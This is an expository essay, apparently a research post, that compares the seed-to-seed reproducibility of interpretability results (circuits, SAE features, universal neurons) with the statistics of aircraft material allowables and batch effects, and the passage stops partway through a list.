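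Circuits found with words from different frequency bands differed in structure but mostly worked on each other's words. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy averaged 88% on the band a circuit came from and 86% on the others. However, circuits found with common words were only 72% accurate on rarer words, while circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on common ones. The circuits for rare words are larger, which probably explains why they transfer better.

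The edges common to all five conditions recovered only 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. But edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70M parameters. Counting edges this way is fairer and gives the opposite impression. The 20 DiscoGP circuits lack such a count. In a smaller test on subject-verb agreement, the edges found in a majority of circuits also recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

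The paper also reports that edges specific to one band raise accuracy on other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. But the gains on a circuit's own band equal the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit, so the added edges seem to include everything outside the strict core, much of which other bands share. These percentages are best read as another measure of how well whole circuits transfer.

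### Keeping edges or keeping components

Whether a circuit seems to work depends on which connections the test leaves intact. Suppose a circuit includes one of the 50 connections that leave an attention head. Edge-level evaluation keeps that connection and replaces the other 49, while source-level evaluation keeps all 50 because the head is part of the circuit.

A circuit that fails edge-level evaluation can look almost perfect under source-level evaluation. In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core had an accuracy of 0.12 at edge level and about 0.97 at source level, a gap of 85 percentage points, compared with 22 points in the 70M model. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, most circuit studies use the more lenient source-level test, so much of the faithfulness reported for some published circuits may come from connections that were not selected as part of the circuit.

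Overlap also depends on whether it is measured over edges or components. The two GPT-2 circuits that share 4.1% of their edges share 64% of their components, but chance would give about 54%, since each circuit uses about 70% of all components. A source-level test would leave most of the network running for either circuit, so it could hardly distinguish them.

### A control with two real mechanisms

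Finding no functional difference is only useful if the method could have detected one. The Pythia researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The model has to copy a word from the prompt after one cue, and ignore the prompt and answer from a table it memorised in training after the other. Six of the ten models learned both rules and passed a separate check that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLPs.

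ACDC's circuits for the two rules had a mean Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. Edges from one rule's circuit gave no benefit on the other rule. ACDC can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they use mostly separate components. It might miss two mechanisms that share most of their components, and such overlap seems more likely in a pretrained language model.

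### One mechanism or many

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues checked every possible circuit in networks small enough to allow it, trained on Boolean functions such as "A and B". They found many circuits that made no errors, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. The number of valid explanations grew quickly with network size. Because the search was exhaustive, the disagreement comes from the tests of a good circuit, which more than one circuit can pass, and not from a small sample or a poor approximation.

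Chen and colleagues argue mathematically that the same should hold in large models. They treat each edge as adding a fixed amount to the output. The number of possible circuits grows rapidly with the number of edges, and if it exceeds the number of distinguishable outputs, two circuits must produce nearly the same output.

The guarantee holds only for a limited number of prompts, because each extra prompt gives circuits another chance to differ. The proof uses a simplified count in which GPT-2 small has 156 edges, one for each head and MLP, and so at most $2^{156}$ circuits. The bound on the number of distinguishable outputs at least doubles with each added prompt, so the guarantee fails by 156 prompts. Counting all 32,491 edges would raise this limit but not remove it. The theorem also has to assume separately that the circuits agree with the full model, since two circuits can agree with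 each other without matching it. The argument makes it plausible that GPT-2 has multiple circuits but does not prove it.

The evidence from pretrained models can be read in two ways. Chen and colleagues conclude that a network contains many mechanisms for the same task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* concludes that there is one mechanism, at least for copying, and that the search returns one of many descriptions of it. The papers share an author, Jingcheng Niu, and their data conflict less than their conclusions. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a mechanism. Two circuits with few edges in common are different mechanisms if a mechanism is a particular set of connections, but they may be the same mechanism if it is the computation those connections carry out.

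Neither study quite establishes its interpretation. Chen and colleagues run their circuits with the rest of the network set to zero, which can't show what the intact network does. In the Pythia study, circuits produce the same answers on each other's prompts, but two circuits that copy a word in different ways would also do that.

The Pythia study also includes an experiment that doesn't rely on circuits. The researchers replaced the model's internal state at the last word with the state from a prompt in another band. In models of at least 160M parameters, the output then followed the other prompt at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. This is good evidence that the model stores the answer in the same form for rare and common words. But the replacement worked best in the last quarter of the layers, where the model may already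 have found the answer, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how the model finds it.

Earlier work also suggests that the computation is stable across training and model scale. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues tracked the circuits for indirect object identification and a counting-type task in Pythia models of up to 2.8B parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training. The algorithm stayed much the same while the attention heads implementing it changed. Because they compared whole heads, their work can't show whether the individual connections were stable.

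A more direct test could use the circuits that Chen and colleagues already have. The first circuit has 1,062 edges that the second doesn't use. Removing only those edges from the full network, while keeping the 96 shared ones, would show whether the second circuit can take over. If accuracy survived the removal of either circuit's unique edges but collapsed when both sets were removed, GPT-2 would have two routes to the answer.

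## How aircraft material allowables bound batch-to-batch scatter

Studies of features and circuits mostly report how much two runs differ on average. Aircraft engineers also get different results from repeated measurements, because batches of the same material vary slightly in strength. They therefore calculate a material allowable, a strength value for design that, with stated confidence, a stated share of the material will exceed.

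### Why a designer needs a low value

Two specimens cut from the same panel rarely break at the same load. Each has its own small flaws, such as voids in the resin or slightly misaligned fibres in a composite, and differences in cutting and gripping add more scatter. Specimens from different batches also differ in chemical composition, which accounts for a good portion of the variation in composite strength, according to *Applications of the Noncentral t–Distribution* (Scholz, 2008).

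If the highest load on a part equalled the material's average strength, about half of all such parts would break under that load. Designers therefore need a strength value that nearly all the material exceeds. Because a strength test destroys the specimen, they have to estimate this value from a sample and allow for the chance that the sample was unusually strong.

### The rule for airliners

The US rule for airliners is section 25.613 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.613). The current wording, in the eCFR's *Material strength properties and material design values* (1964), sets two levels:

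- If the load passes through a single member, and its failure would cost the component its structural integrity, the design value must give 99% probability with 95% confidence.
- If other members can safely take over the load when one fails, 90% probability with 95% confidence is enough.

An A-basis value meets the first level and a B-basis value meets the second. The probability is the share of the material whose strength exceeds the value, and the confidence is how often the method gives a value that is not too high. If many laboratories each tested their own sample and calculated a B-basis value, about 95% of them would get a value no higher than the strength that 90% of the material exceeds.

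Until 1990, the rule required manufacturers to use the A or B values printed in certain military handbooks, such as MIL-HDBK-5 for metals, unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved other values. A 1990 amendment required the two levels instead of the handbook values and did not specify a statistical method, according to the FAA's *Revised Requirement for Material Strength Properties and Design Values for Transport Airplanes* (2002). The amendment also removed the FAA's power to approve other values directly, but the agency restored that power in 2003.

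The FAA's Advisory Circular 25.613-1, *Material Strength Properties and Material Design Values* (2003), gives guidance on the rule. It isn't mandatory, but it describes methods the FAA will accept, including the handbooks' values and statistics. It advises manufacturers to test specimens made with production processes and to account for the effects of heat and moisture on sensitive materials. The rule also allows higher design values under "premium selection", in which the manufacturer tests a specimen of each item before using it.

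An allowable describes the bulk material, so engineers often adjust it for the shape and surroundings of a real part. *Syensqo (Formerly Solvay) EP2190 IMS65 Unitape Gr 145 RC 35% Material Allowables* (Chavez-Salas, 2025), a report from the National Center for Advanced Materials Performance (NCAMP) at Wichita State University, shows the size of these effects for a carbon-fibre tape. One laminate had an average tensile strength of 135 ksi (thousands of pounds per square inch) at room temperature, but only 75 ksi with a hole drilled through it. In a test of how well the layers hold together, average strength fell from 12.6 ksi at room temperature to 5.4 ksi in hot, wet conditions.

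### Calculating the bound

Suppose that strengths follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then 90% of the material is stronger than $\mu - 1.282\sigma$. An engineer who tests $n$ specimens doesn't know $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and has only the sample's mean $\bar X$ and standard deviation $S$. By chance, the mean may be too high or the standard deviation too low. The engineer allows for this by going further below the mean:

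$$B = \bar X - k S.$$

The factor $k$ has to be large enough for the bound to be at or below the true value in 95% of samples:

$$P(\bar X - kS \le \mu - 1.282\,\sigma) = 0.95.$$

Rearranging the inequality gives

$$P\!\left(\frac{Z + 1.282\sqrt n}{S/\sigma} \le k\sqrt n\right) = 0.95, \qquad Z = \frac{\sqrt n\,(\bar X - \mu)}{\sigma}.$$

Here $Z$ has a standard normal distribution. The fraction follows a noncentral t distribution, which depends only on $n$ and the constant 1.282. So $k$ is that distribution's 95th percentile divided by $\sqrt n$, and one table of $k$ works for every normally distributed material. For an A-basis value, 2.326 replaces 1.282.

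The table shows how $k$ changes with sample size and the resulting values for a sample with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5.

| Specimens | $k$ for B-basis | B-basis value | $k$ for A-basis | A-basis value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.16 | 69.2 | 10.55 | 47.2 |
| 10 | 2.35 | 88.2 | 3.98 | 80.1 |
| 30 | 1.78 | 91.1 | 3.06 | 84.7 |
| 100 | 1.53 | 92.4 | 2.68 | 86.6 |
| Unlimited | 1.28 | 93.6 | 2.33 | 88.4 |

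With 30 specimens, the B-basis value is $100 - 1.78 \times 5$, or about 91, and the A-basis value is about 85. More testing raises both, but never above the values in the last row, because it reduces uncertainty about the material without reducing the material's scatter.

Scholz works through a real example of 100 tensile strengths from MIL-HDBK-5. They have a mean of 145 ksi and a standard deviation of 4.47 ksi, which give a B-basis value of 138.2 ksi and an A-basis value of 133.0 ksi.

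### Why the number of batches matters

The formula assumes that every specimen is an independent draw from the whole population. Specimens from the same batch are not independent, because they share whatever made that batch strong or weak. Scholz writes the strength of specimen $j$ from batch $i$ as

$$X_{ij} = \mu + b_i + e_{ij}.$$

The batch effect $b_i$ is the same for every specimen in the batch and has variance $\sigma_b^2$. The specimen effect $e_{ij}$ is different for each one and has variance $\sigma_e^2$. The share of the total variance that lies between batches is

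$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

If $\rho$ is zero, batches don't matter and 30 specimens count as 30 independent results. At the other extreme, suppose three batches have strengths of 95, 100 and 105, and all ten specimens from each batch break at that batch's strength. Testing more than one specimen per batch then adds no information. The engineer has only three independent results, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, so $k$ is 6.16 and the B-basis value is about 69.

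An engineer who ignored the batches would get a very different B-basis value of 92.6, using the standard deviation of all 30 numbers (4.15) and $k = 1.78$. Testing more specimens from the same batches would make the error worse, because $k$ would fall without any new information about how batches differ. It would help to test more batches instead. With five batches and the same standard deviation between them, $k$ would be 3.41 and the B-basis value about 83.

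Batches are expensive, so early in production engineers often test many specimens from only a few batches, and that is when they are most tempted to make this error. Most real materials fall between the two extremes. For these, *Tolerance Bounds and Cpk Confidence Bounds Under Batch Effects* (Scholz and Vangel, 1998) calculates an effective sample size between the number of batches and the number of specimens, then uses it in the ordinary formula.

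### Testing whether batches can be pooled

The NCAMP report follows the *Composite Materials Handbook*, CMH-17, which uses a different method for the cases in between. *Statistical Methods for Calculating Material Allowables for MIL-HDBK-17* (Rust, Todt and colleagues, 1989), written for the handbook's military predecessor, describes an early version. The method starts by testing whether the batches are similar enough to treat as one sample.

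The k-sample Anderson-Darling test compares each batch with all the batches combined. For $m$ batches, with $n_i$ specimens in batch $i$, the statistic is approximately

$$\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m} n_i \int \frac{(F_i - H)^2}{H(1-H)}\,dH.$$

$F_i$ is the share of batch $i$'s results below a given strength, and $H$ is the same share for all batches combined. Dividing by $H(1-H)$ gives more weight to the weakest and strongest results. The statistic averages about 1 if the batches all come from the same population. If it exceeds a critical value somewhat above 1, the engineer can't pool them.

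If the batches pass, the engineer pools them and checks whether the results fit a normal distribution. If they don't, the engineer tries the Weibull and lognormal distributions. If neither fits, the engineer uses a method that assumes none of these distributions.

Many of the datasets in the report have 18 specimens from three batches. With so few results, the test could easily miss a moderate difference between batches, so a pass doesn't prove that they are alike. After a pass, the pooled formula still treats the difference as zero.

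### When the batches differ

If the batches fail the test, the engineer uses analysis of variance (ANOVA), which separates the scatter between batches from the scatter within them. For batches of equal size $n'$, let $\text{MSB}$ be $n'$ times the variance of the batch means, and $\text{MSE}$ the average variance within a batch. The estimated standard deviation for the whole population is

$$S = \sqrt{\frac{\text{MSB}}{n'} + \frac{n'-1}{n'}\,\text{MSE}}.$$

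A new factor $T$ then takes the place of $k$:

$$T = \frac{k_0 - k_1/\sqrt{n'} + (k_1 - k_0)\,w}{1 - 1/\sqrt{n'}}, \qquad w = \sqrt{\frac{u}{u + n' - 1}}, \qquad u = \frac{\text{MSB}}{\text{MSE}}.$$

Here $k_0$ is the ordinary factor for the number of specimens, and $k_1$ is the factor for the number of batches. If the batch means differ no more than chance would produce, $u$ is about 1 and $T$ equals $k_0$. As the scatter within batches shrinks to zero, $u$ grows without limit and $T$ approaches $k_1$.

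The table applies these formulas to three batches of ten specimens, with a mean of 100 and $S$ held at 5.

| Share of variance between batches | $T$ | B-basis value |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.78 | 91.1 |
| 10% | 2.54 | 87.3 |
| 25% | 3.40 | 83.0 |
| 50% | 4.50 | 77.5 |
| 100% | 6.16 | 69.2 |

The value falls quickly at first. A batch share of only 10%, which the pooling test would often miss, lowers it by almost 4 points.

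### One property of a real composite

Chavez-Salas reports the tape's tensile strength along its fibres under five conditions. Strengths are in ksi and adjusted for thickness. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

| Condition | Specimens | Batches | Mean | CV | Batches pooled? | B value | B value, modified CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −67°F | 24 | 4 | 421.0 | 4.3% | No | 364.9 | 373.0 |
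| 75°F | 24 | 4 | 430.6 | 4.7% | No | 341.5 | – |
| 250°F | 18 | 3 | 401.5 | 3.8% | Yes | 371.4 | 353.9 |
| 180°F, wet | 18 | 3 | 384.0 | 5.2% | Yes | 344.8 | – |
| 225°F, wet | 18 | 3 | 361.9 | 4.1% | Yes | 332.7 | 318.7 |

At 75°F the batches failed the pooling test, and ANOVA gave a B value of 341.5 ksi. This is more than 50 ksi below the strength of the weakest of the 24 specimens, which broke at 395.9 ksi. If the engineers had ignored the batches, the ordinary formula would have given about 393 ksi.

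The value is low mostly because four batches give little information about the next one. The report labels ANOVA results from fewer than five batches as estimates and doesn't recommend them for design, because they can be far too conservative. It therefore recommends no B-basis value for this property at room temperature, even after 24 tests.

### Allowing for scatter that the tests missed

The specimens in a qualification programme usually vary less than production material will. The manufacturer typically makes all the batches within two or three weeks, and some of their raw ingredients may come from the same lot, so batches counted as separate may not be fully independent.

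The modified CV method corrects for this by assuming more scatter than the laboratory measured:

- A CV below 4% becomes 6%.
- A CV between 4% and 8% becomes 4% plus half the measured value.
- A CV of 8% or more stays as it is.

At 250°F, the measured coefficient of variation (CV) of 3.8% is modified to 6%, which lowers the B-basis value from 371.4 to 353.9 ksi. NCAMP prefers the modified values where they are available. After about 8 to 15 production batches, engineers can switch to the measured CV.

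At −67°F the method had the opposite effect. The measured data failed the pooling test, and ANOVA gave a B-basis value of 364.9 ksi. The modified method increases the scatter within each batch but leaves the batch means unchanged, so the differences between batches become smaller relative to that scatter. The modified data passed the test, and the engineers pooled the batches and got 373.0 ksi. Assuming more scatter therefore produced a less cautious value. This is defensible if future batches will vary more internally, but the adjustment doesn't show that the differences between batches are harmless.

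### Too few batches

Under CMH-17, a B-basis value needs at least 18 specimens from three batches, and an A-basis value needs at least 55 from five. No property of the tape was tested on five or more batches, so all of its A-basis values are estimates.

Two batches can be nearly useless for setting a lower bound if they differ. For tension across the fibres at −67°F, the laboratory tested 13 specimens from two batches. Their mean strength was 10.27 ksi and the weakest broke at 6.26 ksi, but the B estimate is zero. If most of the scatter lies between the batches, the 13 specimens count as little more than two results. The factor for two results is about 20.6, so the bound can fall below zero for any material that varies by more than about 5%.

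A single batch has the opposite problem, because it contains no information about differences between batches. In a bending test at 225°F, six specimens from one batch had a CV of only 1.4%, and the ordinary formula gave a B estimate of 209.4 ksi. NCAMP also gives an estimate of 165.8 ksi, for which it raises the CV to 8%. CMH-17 hasn't approved this method, and the 8% comes from general experience with composites, not the six specimens.

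### Bounds that assume no particular distribution

With enough specimens, engineers can find a bound without assuming any particular distribution. They take the lowest of 29 results as the B-basis value, or the lowest of 299 as the A-basis value.

The lowest of 29 results is too high only if all 29 specimens are stronger than the value that 90% of the material exceeds. Each has a 90% chance of that, so the chance for all 29 is

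$$0.9^{29} \approx 0.047.$$

This is below 5%, so the confidence is at least 95%. With 28 results the chance would be 5.2%, just over the limit. An A-basis value needs 299 results by the same calculation, since $0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495$. With larger samples, the value need not be the lowest result. For example, the fifth lowest of 100 results is a B-basis value.

The nonparametric method uses only the order of the results, so it needs far more data for an A-basis value than the formula that assumes a normal distribution. For smaller samples, the report uses the Hanson-Koopmans method, which extrapolates below the lowest result and makes a mild assumption about the shape of the distribution.

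The specimens still have to be independent, so the batches must pass the pooling test first. If 30 specimens came from three batches and all the scatter lay between batches, the lowest result would be too high whenever all three batches were stronger than the 90% value. The chance of that is $0.9^3$, or 73%, so the confidence would be 27% instead of 95%.

### Keeping an allowable valid

An allowable applies only to material from the process that produced the test specimens. If the supplier changes the resin or the curing, the old calculation may no longer hold. The rule therefore requires tests of material that meets an approved specification. Chavez-Salas warns aircraft companies not to use the tape's values unless they order it to NCAMP's specification, which also controls the raw materials and the equipment that makes them. A different company that makes parts from the tape has to demonstrate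 equivalency, meaning that it can reproduce the original properties.

Each new batch must also pass acceptance tests. For the tape's tensile strength at 75°F, the report requires a sample of five specimens to have a mean of at least 407.3 ksi and no specimen below 367.9 ksi. These limits are 1.143 and 3.072 standard deviations below the qualification mean, chosen so that each would reject unchanged material 1% of the time.

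Such a small test can catch a large drop in strength but often misses a modest one. If a batch's true mean fell to 407.3 ksi, 5% below the qualification mean, the batch would still pass the limit on the mean about half the time. The 1% figure assumes that the five specimens are independent. If nearly all the scatter lay between batches, the five would have almost the same strength, and the limit on the mean would reject about 13% of batches from an unchanged process. The real figure is probably between 1% and 13%, since the batches at this temperature failed the pooling test.

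Manufacturers can also monitor the supplier's process. Cox, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Using Statistical Process Control to Protect Allowables*, describe a method that Boeing developed for approving a second supplier of an existing material. It uses a capability index, which measures how far the process mean lies above a lower limit $L$:

$$C_L = \frac{\mu - L}{3\sigma}.$$

For a normal population, at least 90% of the material exceeds $L$ when $C_L$ is 0.43 or higher, and at least 99% does when $C_L$ is 0.78 or higher. Engineers can therefore use a lower confidence bound on $C_L$, like a B-basis or A-basis value, to check whether enough of the material exceeds $L$. Once a supplier qualifies, engineers can use standard control charts to look for drift.

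Cox and colleagues simulated more than 150,000 combinations of conditions to compare this method with two older ones. A method with 95% confidence should accept an inadequate supplier at most 5% of the time. The first older method accepted one up to about 75% of the time. The second stayed within 5% but could reject good suppliers. In one example with an adequate supplier, the new method always accepted it, the first older method accepted it at most 5% of the time, and the second never did. That example draws every specimen from one normal distribution, so it doesn't test how the new method performs when batches differ.

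### Materials that need further proof

The main source of allowables for metals is now the *Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization* (MMPDS) handbook, which replaced MIL-HDBK-5 in 2003. Battelle, the research organisation that publishes the handbook, sets out the categories of allowables in *MMPDS* (2024). They use two tolerance bounds, T99 and T90. With 95% confidence, 99% of the material exceeds T99 and 90% exceeds T90.

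| Category | Materials | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A-basis | Conventional metals | T99 or the specification minimum, whichever is lower |
| B-basis | Conventional metals | T90 |
| C-basis | Metals sensitive to the process | T99 or the specification minimum, whichever is lower |
| D-basis | Metals sensitive to the process | T90 |
| S-basis | Either | T99 from data that fall short on sample size or fit to a distribution |

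The specification minimum matters because a supplier may sell any material that meets it. If T99 were higher than the minimum, future deliveries could be weaker than the test data suggest and still meet the specification.

The C and D categories have the same statistical definitions as A and B, but the regulator gives them less weight. They cover metals such as those made by additive manufacturing (3D printing). The FAA's draft policy statement *Use of Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS) Handbook* notes that these metals can differ in strength when made on two machines of the same model. A bound calculated from one company's parts may therefore not hold for another's.

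Under the draft, the FAA would accept A-basis and B-basis values without further proof, as it does now. A manufacturer using C-basis or D-basis values would have to show that its own machines and procedures produce equivalent material, usually with a limited set of tests, and that its process is stable. If the manufacturer later changed an important process setting, it might have to test again. The 2024 edition, the first with a volume for these metals, contained the framework for producing allowables but no allowables for the metals themselves.

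## How far random seeds resemble material batches

A random seed in interpretability is much like a batch in materials testing. All the features in an SAE share one run's starting weights, just as all the specimens cut from a batch share its resin and curing. Measuring more features in the same run therefore reveals little about what the next run will produce.

The two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B each had about 131,000 features and shared 30% of them. Despite the large number of features, a single pair of runs can't show how much the overlap varies from one pair to the next. Treating the features as independent trials would misleadingly make the 30% look accurate to within about a quarter of a percentage point. Gerasimov and colleagues partly address the variation between pairs in their 96-run study by repeating the main estimate with five different anchor SAEs.

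The specimens in a material batch are all tested for the same property, but the features in a run differ from one another. Comparing seeds to batches therefore works best when each run is reduced to one result, such as whether it found a particular feature or what share of a reference SAE's features it recovered.

### Confidence bounds on reappearance

Gerasimov and colleagues treat the number of runs that contain a match for a feature as binomial, meaning that each run is an independent trial with the same chance of success. An engineer would want a lower bound on that chance as well as an estimate. If $s$ of $N$ other runs contain a match, the bound with 95% confidence is the value $p_L$ that solves

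$$\sum_{x=s}^{N} \binom{N}{x}\, p_L^{\,x}\,(1-p_L)^{N-x} = 0.05.$$

When every run contains a match, this reduces to $p_L = 0.05^{1/N}$, the same calculation that gives the 29 and 299 specimens of the distribution-free rule. The bounds below are calculated here from the number of runs; the SAE studies do not report them.

| Runs with a match | Bound for one feature chosen in advance | Bound after searching 16,384 features |
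|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| 8 of 8 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 29 of 29 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 91 of 95 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 95 of 95 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 299 of 299 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

A study with three seeds, like that of Lim and colleagues, can at best produce the record in the top row. A feature that appears in all three of their SAEs might still be missing from most future ones. The nine SAEs of Paulo and Belrose can support a reappearance probability of 0.69.

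With 96 SAEs, a researcher can support the claim that a feature has at least a 90% chance of matching in another run. This takes matches in at least 91 of the 95 other runs, which is also the lowest count that Gerasimov and colleagues call stable. Their cut-off is 0.95, but supporting a 95% claim would take 94 matches. No result from 96 SAEs can support a 99% claim, because a feature with a true probability slightly below 0.99 would still match in all 95 other runs about 38% of the time. A 99% claim needs 299 matches out of 299, and so 300 SAEs including the anchor.

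The middle column applies only if the researcher chooses the feature without looking at the matches, for example because its explanation mentions deception. It does not apply to a feature chosen because it recurred so often. Suppose all 16,384 features had a true probability of just under 0.90. Each would have about a 3.3% chance of scoring 91 or more, so roughly 550 would appear to support a 90% claim, though it would be false for every feature. The actual number of false claims is probably much smaller, because many features in that study recur in nearly every run.

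The last column corrects for the search by dividing the permitted 5% error among all 16,384 features (a Bonferroni correction). Even a feature that appears in all 95 runs then supports a claim of only 0.87, and a 90% claim requires 121 successes without a failure. It would take less compute to pick one promising feature from the existing runs, then train 29 new SAEs and check whether it appears in all of them.

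These bounds also cover only the kind of variation tested. The 96 runs differ only in starting weights, so they resemble batches made from a single lot of resin. For composites, engineers can use long production experience to increase the measured scatter to allow for differences between lots. No comparable record exists for SAEs trained by separate teams on different text.

### Bounds on a circuit's average effect

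Nobody appears to have published a tolerance bound for features or circuits across seeds. The closest work is by Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, which puts confidence bounds on the results of interventions such as activation patching. The method starts by requiring a researcher to state which inputs and which interventions a claim covers. It then treats each test as a random draw from them, with a score between 0 and 1. If the number of tests $n$ is fixed in advance, the true average $\theta$ and the measured one $\hat\theta$ satisfy

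$$|\hat\theta - \theta| \le \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. An accuracy of 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 tests.

Researchers often check results as they come in and stop when the results look good, which invalidates this formula. Asiaee therefore also gives bounds that stay valid no matter when or why the researcher stops. A version of these bounds that adapts to the measured variance needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in the experiments. The same stopping problem would arise for someone who trained SAEs one at a time until a feature's record looked good enough.

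Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Each test ran the model on a corrupted prompt, set the circuit's heads to their values from the clean prompt, and measured how much of the clean behaviour this recovered. Average recovery ranged from 0.959 to 0.972 across the circuits, and 102 to 118 tests were enough to show that each circuit's average was at least 0.90.

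Five circuits of quite different sizes therefore received the same certificate. Asiaee acknowledges that the method accurately estimates a stated quantity but can't determine whether a circuit is the right explanation. The method also bounds an average, whereas an allowable bounds the strength of nearly every item. An average recovery of 0.97 could include complete failure on 3% of prompts. The circuits stay fixed, so the bounds don't cover what a new search would find.

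The experiments also show why the stated conditions matter. Asiaee kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits, and compared the reduced network with the original while swapping in some internal values from another image. The best reduced network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of a swap, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. A composite's allowable also depends on conditions such as heat and moisture.

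### Scatter in the instrument and scatter in the material

The parallel has a serious flaw. A difference in strength between two batches of carbon fibre is a difference in the material itself, but changing an SAE's seed leaves the network unchanged. Two SAEs that learn different features from the same network are more like two instruments giving different readings of the same specimen.

Manufacturers separate these two sources of scatter by measuring the same parts repeatedly, in what they call a gauge study. For interpretability, the equivalent would be to train several networks from different seeds and several SAEs on each. A result from SAE $j$ on network $i$ would then be

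$$Y_{ij} = \mu + m_i + a_{ij},$$

where $m_i$ is the effect of the network, with variance $\sigma_m^2$, and $a_{ij}$ is the effect of the SAE, with variance $\sigma_a^2$. The average of $r$ SAEs on one network has variance $\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_a^2/r$. Training more SAEs reduces the second term but not the first. A study of one network, however many SAEs it includes, can estimate only $\sigma_a^2$. *PhysSAE* comes closest to a gauge study, because it varies both seeds, but its networks solve differential equations.

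Confusing the two kinds of scatter also has different consequences in the two fields. Suppose a material's strength has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 3, and the testing machine adds random error with a standard deviation of 4. The measured standard deviation is then 5, so even with unlimited data the B-basis value is 93.6 instead of 96.2. The designer loses some performance, but the design stays safe. In interpretability, however, an SAE that misses a feature for deception makes the network look safer than it is.

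The distinction changes if a company uses an SAE in a product, such as a monitor that raises an alarm when certain features fire. The SAE is then part of the material, and a retrained one may perform worse. But the company can test the monitor itself instead of inferring its quality from other runs, because testing doesn't destroy a monitor as it does a strength specimen, and every copy of the monitor is identical. This resembles the "premium selection" that the airliner rule in the eCFR allows. A bound across seeds is most useful for claims about a procedure, such as that anyone who follows this recipe will get a monitor that works.

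### Networks trained again from scratch

A retrained network is the literal counterpart of a new batch. Researchers have retrained networks far less often than SAEs, because training a network takes much more compute.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five versions of GPT-2 trained from different seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activity correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the correlation expected after a random rotation of the other model's neurons, and called a neuron universal if the remainder, averaged across the other models, exceeded 0.5. About 1.3% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium (1,253 of 98,304) were universal, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

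Most universal neurons had clear interpretations, such as firing after a comma or in medical text. A neuron with a close match in one model usually had one in all the others. Even so, four matches out of four support a lower bound of only 0.47 on the probability that a neuron reappears. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) later followed five GPT-2 small models through training and found that universal neurons largely stayed universal, especially in deeper layers. Removing them significantly changed the models' predictions.

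The networks may represent the same things despite the low percentages. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work, mostly on vision models, in which networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same individual directions. Unstable SAE features show a similar pattern within a single network.

Attention heads recur across seeds more reliably in function than in location. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in Pythia models of four sizes, with nine seeds per size. Such heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in every size of model, but their location varied. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

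The curves showing how this attention developed had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size trained from different seeds. But any two curves that start low and rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly. Trott also tracked only the strongest head at each checkpoint and didn't test whether these heads affect the output. Still, the result suggests that training reliably produces a head of this kind somewhere in the network.

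At the level of whole models, *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia collection, giving 10 seeds at each of five model sizes. The seeds also changed the order of the training data, which most SAE studies hold fixed. Performance and internal representations were largely stable, with some exceptions. Ten seeds is a lot for a language model, but finding a property in all ten only supports the claim that the next seed has at least a 0.74 chance of showing it.

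Networks can also reach the same answers by different algorithms. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues studied small networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face, so that 9 + 5 gives 2. The networks placed the numbers around a circle. Some used what the researchers called the Clock algorithm, which adds the angles of the two numbers. Others used the Pizza algorithm, which starts from the midpoint between them:

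$$\tfrac12\bigl[(\cos\alpha, \sin\alpha) + (\cos\beta, \sin\beta)\bigr] = \cos\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\,\Bigl(\cos\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\Bigr).$$

The direction of the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle gives half the sum of their angles, up to a half turn, which is enough to recover the answer. But the midpoint's distance from the centre shrinks to zero when the numbers lie opposite each other, a weakness of the Pizza algorithm that the Clock algorithm doesn't share. Small changes to the settings or starting weights could switch a network from one algorithm to the other. In this case the runs disagree because the networks themselves differ, as batches of a material can, so a better method of analysis would not remove the disagreement.

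It's also unclear which population a sample of networks should represent. Trott points out that nobody has defined a representative sample of language models, and that the available models reflect particular research and commercial interests. A new batch is more of the same material, but a company's next model usually has a different design and different training data. That makes it closer to a new alloy, and engineers wouldn't apply one alloy's allowable to another.

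### Which quantities could have a bound

An allowable also requires a quantity that can be ordered from worse to better, such as strength, where the designer worries about the parts in the low tail. The identities of features and circuits have no such order. A feature for the string "Tor" is neither higher nor lower than one for the phrase "so as to", and a circuit that uses one attention head isn't a weaker version of a circuit that uses another.

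A researcher can get round this by asking a yes-or-no question, as with reappearance, or by measuring how well the feature or circuit does something. Several existing measurements would work:

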